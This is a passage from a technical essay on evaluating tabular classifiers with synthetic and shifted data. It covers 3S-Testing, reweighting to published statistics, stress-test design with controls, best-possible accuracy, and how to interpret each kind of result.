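The correction moves a synthetic patient who is 1.5 standard deviations above average in height and 1.5 below in weight to only 0.47 above and 0.47 below. If the original draws were normal, the corrected records have the same distribution as draws from a normal distribution with the full covariance. The correction is therefore more useful for the output of a joint generator whose correlations are slightly wrong.

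Ounissi and colleagues also prove a limit on the size of the change:

‖Ŝ − S‖ ≤ √p σ_max ‖R^½ − R_S^½‖,

where S and Ŝ are the data before and after correction, p is the number of synthetic records, σ_max is the largest standard deviation of any column, and R and R_S are the real and synthetic correlation matrices. If the correlations were almost right and no columns were nearly redundant, the values barely move. In tests on five datasets, the correction largely preserved the distributions of single features and the performance of classifiers.

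Those distributions can change when the correction is large, because each new value blends several old ones. For example, a smoking column of zeros and ones would end up containing fractions. The proof also requires that no column be an exact linear combination of others, so the tester would have to remove the total hospital stay column and recompute it later. For a classifier test, it makes sense to correct each class separately.

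Synthetic records with the right correlations can still break many other relations. In the earlier example of three yes-or-no features, every correlation is already zero, so matching correlations would change nothing and half the synthetic records would still be impossible. Matching helps more with inequalities. If the lowest and highest haemoglobin levels have a correlation of 0.9, drawing them from a normal distribution with that correlation lowers the share of synthetic patients whose lowest level exceeds their highest from 24% to 1.3%.

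### 3S-Testing

*Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues, 2023) presents 3S-Testing, short for "Synthetic data for Subgroup and Shift Testing", a method designed for testing classifiers on synthetic records. It is meant for small subgroups and for populations that differ from the one the test data came from, because real test data run short in both cases.

1. Train a conditional generator, which can produce records with specified values for chosen features, on the real test set. Van Breugel and colleagues used CTGAN, a GAN for tables.
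2. Choose the features to control and the distribution they should have. For a subgroup, these might be a fixed race and sex. For an older population, they might be ages drawn from a normal distribution with a higher mean.
3. Draw values for the chosen features, and have the generator produce the remaining features and the label to go with them.
4. Score the classifier on these records.
5. Repeat with several generators trained from different random starting points. Report the mean score, plus or minus two standard deviations of the scores.

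If c denotes the chosen features, the synthetic records follow

p_new(x_c) p(x_rest | x_c).

Independent sampling also starts from marginals that the tester specifies, but it lacks the second factor, which makes every other value depend on the chosen ones.

Van Breugel and colleagues argue that a generator trained on the same small test set can still bring an improvement, because it learns from all the records and applies what it learns to the small group. They acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive, since the training adds no information. In their illustration, a rare class has the same shape as a common one but lies elsewhere, so the generator can learn the shape from the common class and needs the few rare records only to find the position.

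They tested this on five medical and financial tables. In each, they used about 28% of the records to train the classifiers, 7% as the test set, and the remaining 65% to measure the "true" accuracy of each group. For intersecting subgroups, such as young women or Black men, estimates from 3S had a mean absolute error of 11.90, compared with 20.29 for the held-out test set, averaged over a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network. The 3S error, presumably in percentage points, is clearly lower but still large. A group with a true accuracy of 80% could easily appear to have 68% or 92%.

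By the same argument about shapes, the method is likely to fail when a disease shows different signs in a minority group and the test set contains few of its members. The generator may then give them the signs typical of the majority, and the classifier would appear to work equally well for everyone, which is the mistake a subgroup test is supposed to catch. Collecting more real records reduces this danger, but it also makes synthetic records less necessary. With 400 real patients from the group, the standard error at 80% accuracy is two percentage points, so adding records from a generator with a bias of five points would make the estimate worse.

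### From American to British patients

Van Breugel and colleagues trained classifiers and a generator on American prostate cancer patients, and tried to predict the classifiers' accuracy on British ones. They took the distribution of some features from the British data and generated everything else, including survival, from the relations in the American data. The table gives the mean error in the predicted accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1.

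| Method | British data used | Mean error |
|---|---|---|
| 3S-Testing | some features | 0.023 |
| American records selected to match | some features | 0.180 |
| Difference of confidences | all features, no labels | 0.201 |
| Importance reweighting | all features, no labels | 0.215 |
| Thresholded confidence | all features, no labels | 0.249 |
| American test set, unchanged | none | 0.258 |

Estimating the British accuracy from the American test set alone would have given an error of about 26 percentage points. 3S was off by about two points, and was the only method shown to rank the classifiers correctly. Van Breugel and colleagues suggest that the three methods with more data did worse because they rely on the classifiers' predicted probabilities, which suit neural networks better than the other classifiers commonly used on tabular data.

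These results are tentative because they cover only one pair of countries. The American sample was balanced so that half the patients had died, although 94% of patients in the full dataset survived. The British sample was also balanced. The accuracies therefore do not apply to ordinary patients in either country. 3S also used the British patients' actual values for the chosen features, which provide more information than a published mean and standard deviation.

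The comparison with selected American records is also hard to interpret. The selection method keeps or discards each American patient at random, so that the chosen features match the British distribution. It uses the same British information as 3S and makes the same assumption about the other features, so the two should agree with unlimited data. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute much of the selection method's error to random variation. Some of the generator's errors may also have moved the 3S estimate in the right direction by chance. For AdaBoost, one of the classifiers, selection was more accurate than 3S, with an error of 0.028 against 0.051.

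In another experiment, van Breugel and colleagues shifted one feature at a time. They created the reference data by selecting records from a large real set so that only that feature's distribution changed. This selection kept the other features' relation to it the same. Good results there show that the generator learned the relation, but not that the relation would hold in a new hospital. The researchers agree that assumptions about the shift need care, especially when it is large, but reply that the trend across several scenarios can be informative even when the absolute scores are wrong.

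They also say that synthetic test data may fail when there are only a few real records or when there are plenty. They add that GANs are hard to train and tune, and suggest the interval from several generators as a safeguard.

### The error hidden in a single synthetic dataset

A tester who treats one synthetic dataset as a sample of real patients will be far too confident in the score. Suppose five generators, trained on the same real records, produce 10,000 patients each, and a classifier scores 78%, 83%, 80%, 86% and 81% on them. The usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.4 points for any one of these scores, but the standard deviation across the five is 3.0 points, nearly eight times as much. The 3S interval, the mean plus or minus two standard deviations, runs from about 75.5% to 87.7%.

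Van Breugel and colleagues checked such intervals on 20 random splits of the data. With five or ten generators, the intervals were narrower than those from resampling the test set and contained the true accuracy more often. But computing time grows in proportion to the number of generators, and they used a single generator for their other experiments, including those that produced the errors of 11.90 and 0.023.

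The spread between generators does not include errors they share. If the real test set happens to contain too few mild cases, all five generators will learn from the same unrepresentative sample. The tester can include this source of error in the spread by resampling the real records with replacement before training each generator. An error that comes from the type of generator, such as a tendency to drop rare categories, will still affect all five. The tester can detect it by comparing different types of generator, or by scoring the classifier on a group with enough real patients to check the synthetic result directly.

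### A theoretical bound on the true error

Hoang Thanh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error is theoretically and practically doable*, ask what a few real records and many synthetic ones can prove about a classifier. They divide the space of possible records, labels included, into regions. Let pᵢ be the share of real records in region i. Pick one real and one synthetic record from the region at random, and let dᵢ be the probability that the classifier is right about one and wrong about the other. With unlimited data,

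true error rate ≥ synthetic error rate − Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ.

A better generator makes the last term smaller. The inequality requires synthetic records to fall into each region as often as real ones do. Sampling each feature independently violates this requirement whenever it fills regions that contain almost no real records.

For finite samples, the bound needs a further margin. For error rates it is

B = √( ½ ln(1/δ) × Σᵢ(gᵢ/g)² ),

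where gᵢ/g is the share of the synthetic records in region i, the sum covers the regions that contain real records, and δ is one part of the permitted probability of being wrong. Hoang Thanh and colleagues emphasize that the number of real records does not appear explicitly in their bound. It still matters a great deal. In their method, OSYN, each real record is the centre of its own region, so with n real records the sum is at least 1/n. With 40 real records and δ = 5%, the margin is at least 19 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result, gives the same margin for 40 real records with no synthetic data at all. If the classifier's error rate is 10% on both kinds of record, the bound proves nothing.

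OSYN may still be useful as an estimate. It generates many synthetic records and keeps those that make the lower bound on the error as high as possible, so it deliberately chooses records unfavourable to the classifier where the real data allow it. Hoang Thanh and colleagues report that its estimates were more accurate than those of existing methods on simulated and tabular data. But the true share of patients in each region is unknown, so OSYN estimates it from the generator, and the result depends on the generator getting that share right.

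### When only a table of means is available

The hardest case is a population known only from a published table of means and standard deviations. No method can recover the correlations from such a table, so they have to come from another source or remain uncertain.

A tester with real records from another hospital can borrow the relations between features from them. The easiest way is to shift and stretch each numerical column within each class:

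x_new = μ_target + (σ_target/σ_source)(x − μ_source).

This gives the published means and standard deviations and leaves every correlation unchanged. It doesn't work for yes-or-no columns, and it can break equations between features and push values out of range. 3S can also use published figures, by drawing a feature such as age from the published distribution and generating the rest. If the tester sets several features this way, drawing them independently would lose the relations between them, so the tester also needs a source for their joint distribution.

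El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, weight real patients instead of generating synthetic records. They choose the weights so that the statistics of the hospital's weighted patients match the published table.

1. List the published statistics, such as the mean age of patients with and without the disease. Averages of squared values can be included to match the standard deviations.
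2. Find non-negative weights that add up to 1 and reproduce those statistics in the real records.
3. Since many sets of weights usually do so, choose the most even one, measured by entropy.
4. Compute the classifier's weighted accuracy or AUC.

The solution has the form wᵢ ∝ e^(ν·zᵢ), where zᵢ lists patient i's contributions to the statistics and ν is a vector that the computer adjusts until the weighted statistics match the table. This again follows from the principle of maximum entropy, which justified independent normals when the tester knew nothing else. Here the principle starts from real patients, so the weights change their distribution only as much as the table requires. Each record's feature values and label come from the same real patient.

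Precision falls quickly as the populations diverge. Suppose ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten years in both populations, and the mean is 50 at home and 60 in the target. A 70-year-old then gets 7.4 times the weight of a 50-year-old, and 5,000 records give about as much precision as 1,840 equally weighted ones. If the target mean were 70, the equivalent would be about 90. The method also requires that the home population include every kind of patient in the target. Software can detect some violations of this requirement. For example, if the home data contain no smokers, no weights will reproduce a published share of smokers.

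El-Hay and Yanover measured the effect of unreported correlations by simulation. They matched the mean and variance of ten features in each outcome class and let the correlations differ between the home and target populations. The AUC was about 0.84 or 0.85 in the home population and 0.73 in the target. The average error of the reweighted estimate was 0.011 for a weak shift in the correlations, 0.019 for a medium shift and 0.043 for a strong one. Even with a strong shift, the error was less than half that of using the home AUC unchanged.

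They then tried real published tables, using British primary-care records to estimate how three stroke risk scores had performed on women with an irregular heartbeat in other databases. For one of the scores, ATRIA, the 95% confidence interval of the estimate overlapped the actual AUC in three of six databases. In two others, the estimate was closer to the actual AUC than the British AUC was. Some of the remaining error may come from differences in how outcomes were recorded, which weighting the patients cannot correct. The British analysis counted deaths as well as strokes because primary-care records often miss fatal strokes.

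Stretching and reweighting can both match the same table but give very different accuracies. Suppose that, in the height and weight example, the published standard deviations are half those at home and the means are the same. Stretching keeps the correlation at 0.9, and the classifier that uses both features has an accuracy of 98.9%. Reweighting normally distributed data lowers the correlation to 0.66, because it mostly removes people who are unusually tall and heavy or unusually short and light, and the accuracy is 89.9%.

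Reweighting is usually the better choice if the tester has enough labelled records that overlap with the target population. For patients unlike any in those records, stretching or a conditional generator is the only option. In either case, the tester can report how much the score depends on the assumed correlation. The next table shows this for the original height and weight example, with the means and variances held fixed.

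| Assumed correlation | Weight and height | Weight only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| 0.45 | 69.1% | 69.1% |
| 0.7 | 75.0% | 69.1% |
| 0.9 | 87.4% | 69.1% |
| 0.95 | 94.3% | 69.1% |

If comparable hospitals have correlations between 0.7 and 0.95, the accuracy of the classifier that uses height could be anywhere from 75% to 94%. It beats the weight-only classifier at every correlation in that range, so the tester can choose between them without knowing the exact correlation.

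With more than two features, the tester should not vary each correlation separately, because many combinations are impossible. If one feature has a correlation of 0.9 with each of two others, those two must have a correlation of at least 0.62 with each other. Taking complete correlation matrices from several real datasets avoids this problem. If no related dataset exists, the range of possible accuracies may be too wide to help. For example, with no restriction on the correlation between weight and height, the accuracy of the classifier that uses them could be anywhere from 60% to almost 100%.

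## How should a stress test be built, and what does its score show?

A stress test measures a classifier's performance under deliberately changed conditions to find where it fails. The change is usually a distribution shift, a difference between the classifier's training data and the data it is later used on, such as data from an older population or a new laboratory instrument. Sampling each feature independently also changes the conditions, but it removes every relation between features at once, which would not happen in any real hospital's patient data.

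A more useful test follows these steps.

1. Write down the claim to test, including the result that would refute it.
2. Choose a change that could happen, and a range of sizes for it.
3. Decide which relations between the features and the label the change leaves alone.
4. Explain why the labels are still right after the change.
5. Generate records that keep the chosen relations and obey the rules of the domain.
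6. Score the classifier on control datasets as well as on the shifted one.
7. Report the uncertainty from the sample and from the generator.

### The claim and the shift

No test can show that a classifier is robust in general, because the data can change in endless ways, but a tester can check a narrower claim, such as "accuracy stays above 80% if patients become half a standard deviation heavier".

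*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes three types of stress test. Stratified tests compare performance across subgroups, shifted tests measure average performance on a changed distribution, and contrastive tests measure how a specific change to a single record affects the output. An average can hide finer patterns, so a tester should at least report the accuracy for each class.

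Hu and Ghelichi varied one factor at a time in their tests of TabPFN, including the number of training records and the share of wrong labels, which they raised from 0 to 35%. Readers can therefore trace a fall in performance to a single cause. But Hu and Ghelichi conclude that TabPFN is robust to imperfect data in general, even though all their tables were artificial and the test records resembled the training records. Their results support a claim about cluttered or mislabelled tables of that kind, but not about distribution shift.

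A generic disturbance is a poor substitute for a change that could occur. In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) trained 18 classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from one of two makes of scanner, and measured how their performance changed on real X-rays from the other. They then compared two ways of predicting that change. The first altered the brightness, contrast, sharpness or blur of the original test images, and the second used a generative model to redraw each image as if the other scanner had taken it.

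The changes on the redrawn images had a correlation of 0.93 with the real changes, compared with 0.30 for the best of the simple alterations. The classifiers trained on one make did better on the other make's images than on images from their own make, and only the redrawn images predicted this. The method may rank individual classifiers less well than the 0.93 suggests, because Kendall's rank correlation, which uses only their order, was 0.49. On mammograms, the redrawn images predicted the direction of the change in 96% of cases but understated its size. The generator had also trained on images from the target scanners, though without diagnoses, so the method needs some data from the new conditions.

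For tabular data, knowledge of the subject can suggest which changes to test. *Are Tabular Foundation Models Robust to Realistic Query Distribution Shifts* (2026) used six datasets on gut bacteria. It kept the bacteria that best distinguished the classes and altered the rest of the data by removing common but uninformative bacteria, turning more values into zeros, or replacing zeros with false readings. All three changes lowered performance, and the false readings lowered it most. A tester who shifted only the most informative columns would have missed these effects.

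### The relations that stay fixed

A shift in one feature does not fully define a test, because the correct labels can depend on what caused the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music-streaming service that predicts which users will cancel. Recorded activity may fall because users listen less, in which case more of them will cancel. It may also fall because the software fails to match some users to their listening records and fills in zeros, in which case they are no more likely to cancel than before. The activity column can look the same in both cases.

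Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and tried to estimate the classifier's F1-score without new labels. Reweighting old records to match the new activity levels gave an average error of 0.01 when behaviour had changed and 0.16 when the matching had failed. Moving the activity values and keeping the old labels gave an average error of 0.41 when behaviour had changed and 0.05 when the matching had failed. When both causes were present, the error was 0.11 for reweighting and 0.36 for moving the values, both larger than the 0.06 from assuming that nothing had changed.

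The height and weight example shows how much the choice can matter. The two features have a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and the classifier that computes weight − 0.9 × height is right about 87.4% of patients. Suppose the average weight at the clinic now rises by 0.5 standard deviations, for one of these reasons:

- The clinic opens a branch in a region where people are bigger. Weight rises by 0.5 and height by 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 in both classes.
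- People put on weight. Weight rises by 0.5 in both classes and height stays the same.
- A new referral rule sends the clinic heavier patients from the same population. Height and diagnosis keep their old relations to weight, so the share of patients with the disease rises from 50% to about 60%.

In the first two cases, both classes' weighted sums rise by the same amount, t. The threshold was originally 0.5 from each class's mean, and the standard deviation within each class is √0.19 = 0.436, so

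accuracy = ½[Φ((0.5 + t)/0.436) + Φ((0.5 − t)/0.436)].

If height follows weight, t is 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.095, and the accuracy is ½(91.4% + 82.4%) = 86.9%. If height stays the same, t is 0.5, and the accuracy is ½(98.9% + 50.0%) = 74.5%. The classifier then detects almost every case of the disease but wrongly flags half the healthy patients.

| Reason for the rise in weight | Weight and height | Weight only | Best possible |
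|---|---|---|---|
| No rise | 87.4% | 69.1% | 87.4% |
| Bigger people | 86.9% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Weight gain | 74.5% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| New referral rule | 87.8% | 70.5% | 87.8% |

The conditional generator in 3S-Testing would produce the referral case if the tester shifted only weight, and the case of bigger people if the tester also fixed the proportion of each class. Neither setting reproduces weight gain, which changes the relation between height and weight. The tester can simulate weight gain without a generator by adding 0.5 to the weight of every real patient in the test set.

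The old labels can be kept here because the disease causes weight gain, not the other way round. If extra weight caused the disease, some healthy patients would fall ill and their labels would be wrong. A badly adjusted scale would produce the same records and the same 74.5%, and the old labels would still be correct, but the remedy would be to repair the scale.

Testing several sizes of shift is more informative than testing one. Accuracy is 83.7% with a weight gain of 0.25 standard deviations, 74.5% with 0.5 and 56.3% with 1. It falls below 80% at a gain of about 0.36 standard deviations, which the clinic can compare with the changes it has seen.

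After shifting a column, the tester has to recalculate any column derived from it, such as body-mass index, and check the records against the known rules. Discarding records that break a rule changes the distribution again, so the tester should report how many were discarded. Limits taken from the training data need more care, because a real shift may bring values outside them, such as patients heavier than any in the training set. *TabularBench* uses the smallest and largest training values as bounds for its credit data, which is reasonable for small changes to existing records.

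### The controls

A fall in the score from real to shifted synthetic records may come from the shift or from the generator. To separate them, the tester scores the same classifier on up to four datasets:

- real held-out records (score R);
- unshifted synthetic records from a generator that keeps the relations between features (U);
- shifted records from the same generator (S);
- independently sampled records, if wanted (I).

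The total fall is then

R − S = (R − U) + (U − S).

Let R be the classifier's score on real records and U its score on unshifted synthetic records. R − U measures the generator's error, as far as it affects this classifier. The real records should not have been used to train the classifier or fit the generator. If S is the score on shifted synthetic records, U − S measures the effect of the shift. If I is the score on records from an independent sampler, U − I measures the effect of removing the relations between features, provided that sampler uses the same marginals and class proportions as the generator.

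The split is approximate because the generator's error may change with the shift. A generator might, for example, learn a correlation of 0.85 between height and weight instead of 0.9 and get everything else right.

| Test records | Perfect generator | Generator with correlation 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Real (R) | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Unshifted (U) | 87.4% | 82.8% |
| Shifted, bigger people (S) | 86.9% | 82.2% |
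| Shifted, weight gain (S) | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Independently sampled (I) | 64.5% | 64.5% |

Scores on unshifted records from the flawed generator are almost five points too low. For the small shift, this error nearly cancels in U − S, which is about 0.6 points with either generator. For weight gain, the flawed generator gives a difference of about 9 points instead of 13. A large difference between R and U is therefore a reason to improve the generator before interpreting any shifted score.

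A generator can be poor even when the difference is small, since errors can cancel or affect only the shifted records. If the clinic has data from an earlier change, such as the opening of a previous branch, the tester can build the stress test from the records from before that change and check whether it predicts what happened.

### The best possible accuracy

A classifier may score low on shifted records because it handles the change badly or because the task has become harder. Comparing its score with the best accuracy that any classifier could reach on the same records helps to distinguish these two explanations. In the weight-gain case, the best possible accuracy is still 87.4%, because the classes are as far apart as before. The classifier loses 13 points only because its threshold is now in the wrong place, and moving the threshold by 0.5 would recover them.

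The best possible accuracy on independently sampled records is 69.1%. The classifier's accuracy falls about 23 points, from 87.4% to 64.5%. About 18 of those points come from the lower maximum and about 5 from the classifier's use of a correlation that no longer exists.

Few generators have a formula for this limit, but a tester who can compute each class's density can estimate it by simulation. Frasch and colleagues describe two ways. One is to generate many records, assign each to its most probable class under the generator, and count how often the record came from that class. The other is to average the probability of each record's most probable class. They prove that the average always varies less than the count. In the height and weight example, the count needs more than five times as many records for the same precision.

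Neural generators seldom provide a usable density, but normalizing flows such as Glow do. These models use a reversible transformation to turn simple normal distributions into complicated ones. Such a transformation cannot make classes easier or harder to separate, so Theisen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating State-of-the-Art Classification Models Against Bayes Optimality*, calculate the limit for the simple distributions instead. They found that some modern classifiers came very close to the limit on the generated data and others did not. In every case, the limit applies to data from the generator rather than to data from real patients.

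### Reporting the uncertainty

The real control score is often the least precise. With 400 held-out patients and an accuracy of 87.4%, its standard error is 1.7 percentage points, so we can't reliably detect a two-point generator error from R − U. Generating more synthetic records does not reduce that standard error.

To measure the uncertainty from the generator, the tester can train several generators on resampled real records and compute U − S for each. Suppose five generators give unshifted scores of 84%, 88%, 86%, 89% and 87%, and shifted scores of 72%, 76%, 73%, 77% and 75%. Each set of scores has a standard deviation of about two points, but the differences are 12, 12, 13, 12 and 12, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Treating the two sets as unrelated would give the difference a standard deviation of 2.8 points. The effect of a shift can therefore be much more certain than the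 accuracy after it, although these standard deviations don't reflect any error common to all five generators.

### Neighbours of real records

Another kind of test adds a little random noise to each feature of a real record and keeps the record's label. This is a fair test of measurement error. If the noise on height and weight has a standard deviation of 0.3, the classifier's accuracy falls from 87.4% to 80.0%, as it would in a clinic with equally imprecise instruments.

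Scoring a classifier on noisy records against their original labels is not a fair test if those records are supposed to represent new patients, because their true labels may differ. A patient with the average height and weight of the healthy class has a 7% probability of disease. The probability is 91% for a patient half a standard deviation heavier and half a standard deviation shorter, so the best classifier should change its answer.

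Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Robustness*, use neighbours without assigning them labels. They point out that a classifier's measured resistance to attack depends on which records are in the test set. In their illustration, the same decision tree scores 0.7 on one test set and 0.4 on another with slightly different records. They therefore propose a stricter measure, resilience. The classifier must be right about the original record, and no permitted manipulation may change its answer at any point in a small box around that record. This makes the score depend somewhat less on which records were chosen, but it penalizes a classifier that correctly changes its answer within the box.

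### Worst-case changes

To test a neural network, TabularBench takes a record that the network classifies correctly and searches for a small change that makes the network misclassify it without breaking the table's rules. The search combines a method that follows the slope of the network's error with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and alters the most successful attempts.

Classifiers with similar accuracy on ordinary records can differ widely in accuracy under attack. On a dataset of web addresses, five networks with standard training scored between 92.5% and 94.4% on ordinary records, but between 8.9% and 58.0% under attack. On credit applications, one of the networks fell from 68.3% to zero. On malware data, none lost more than two percentage points.

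The rules make a large difference to such tests. Among networks with standard training, TabularBench found no relation between scores against attacks that ignored the rules and scores against attacks that obeyed them. Yet *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that only 28 of 53 studies accounted for relations between features. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an attack that ignored the rules changed a category code in network traffic to values as high as 247,739, which correspond to no category. Enforcing the rules prevented this and took little extra time.

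A worst-case score is relevant when someone has a reason to deceive the classifier, as a phisher does. It does not estimate accuracy under an ordinary shift, such as a change in patients' weights, because ordinary shifts are not chosen to cause the most errors. TabularBench also attacks only examples of the critical class, such as phishing addresses, so a network that labeled every address as phishing would get a perfect robustness score.

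### Shifts defined by properties of the dataset

A tester who does not know which features will change can instead define the shift by summary properties of the whole dataset, as Deeva, Amerkhanova and Kropacheva do in *Evaluating robustness of tabular models under meta-features based shifts*. Their evolutionary algorithm splits the real records into training and test sets that differ as much as possible in one property while keeping the balance of classes. Performance fell when the sets differed in properties connected with the label, such as mutual information, which measures how much the features reveal about the label. Differences in the spread of the features had little effect.

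When no such split resembled the real shift, the researchers generated synthetic records whose properties matched those of the target data. On an electricity dataset, the F1-scores of four models on these records differed from their scores on real shifted data by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.18 for a random split. On California housing data, the average difference was 0.11 for both the synthetic records and the random split. Matching two properties instead of three reduced the difference for the synthetic records to 0.07.

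The method depends on knowing the target's properties. Measuring the mutual information between the features and the label requires labelled target records, and a tester who has enough of them could score the classifier on them directly. Many different datasets can share the same few properties, and some of these datasets contain impossible records, so the tester still has to check the relations between features.

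### What off-manifold records are good for

Off-manifold records are useful when the right response does not depend on a diagnosis. A developer can enter a four-year-old who is 180 cm tall to see whether the software crashes, swaps two columns or returns a missing value. Records with negative weights or unknown categories can be used in the same way.

Impossible records can also test input validation, which should stop them before they reach the classifier. TabularBench describes systems that quarantine any input that breaks a rule. In this test, the system should reject a record of a pregnant man or an inconsistent hospital stay. The tester should report the share of impossible records the system rejects and the share of real records it rejects by mistake.

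Many off-manifold records break no explicit rule, and a classifier might abstain on them or ask for a human decision. Research on outlier detection has long used independent sampling to create such records. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Outlier Detection with Realistic Synthetic Data* (2020) produces "dependency outliers" by fitting a distribution to each feature and sampling the features independently. *ADBench* (2022) includes them among its four types of anomaly, and *MacrOData* (2026) creates similar ones by reversing correlations or shuffling values.

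Sampling each feature independently still produces some ordinary records, especially when a table has few features or weak correlations. A low rejection rate may therefore mean few test records were unusual.

How a classifier abstains also matters. Calzavara and colleagues show how to make any classifier return "no reliable prediction" wherever a small manipulation might change its output. This rule catches records near the boundary between classes, but an off-manifold record can be far from it. For example, the logistic regression that gave a heavy, short patient a 99.9996% probability of disease would not abstain.

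### What each result permits

A high score on shifted records is weak evidence of robustness because the shift may not have changed anything the classifier relies on. In one experiment in *Explanation Shift* (2023), the outcome depended on two features, and moving a third, unrelated feature by one standard deviation left the model's performance unchanged. The shift may also make the task easier, as the new referral rule did. When features are sampled independently, redundant ones can raise the score by more than 20 points.

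The classifier may also have succeeded by luck, and may fail under a different shift. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trained models that performed similarly on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data, and warns that good performance on unfamiliar data can be accidental.

Synthetic records may also leave out difficult cases. Hoang Thanh and colleagues derive an upper limit on a classifier's error from its synthetic score, but the limit applies to an average that weights each kind of record by how often the generator produces it. Suppose mild cases make up 20% of real patients and 2% of synthetic ones, and the classifier misclassifies half of them. These mistakes add ten percentage points to the error rate on real patients but only one to the error rate on synthetic patients.

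In the table, "close" means within the reported uncertainty.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| U is far from R | The generator misrepresents something that affects this classifier. The shifted score is not yet interpretable. |
| U is close to R, and S is much lower | The classifier loses accuracy under this shift, if the assumptions about relations and labels hold. |
| S is low, and the best possible accuracy is much higher | A different threshold or a retrained model could recover some of the loss. |
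| S is low, and so is the best possible accuracy | The shift makes the classes harder to separate. Better features may help, but a better classifier using the same ones will not. |
| U and S are both close to R | The test found no loss for this shift at this size. Other shifts remain untested. |
| S is higher than U | The shift may have made the task easier or moved records away from the boundary. This is not evidence of robustness. |
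| I is much lower than U | Removing the relations made the task harder, or the classifier relies on them, or both. This is not a defect in the classifier. |
| I is close to U or higher | The classifier may ignore the relations, or independent sampling may have made redundant features more informative. This is not evidence of robustness. |
| The system accepts impossible records | Input validation has failed, whatever class the classifier assigns. |
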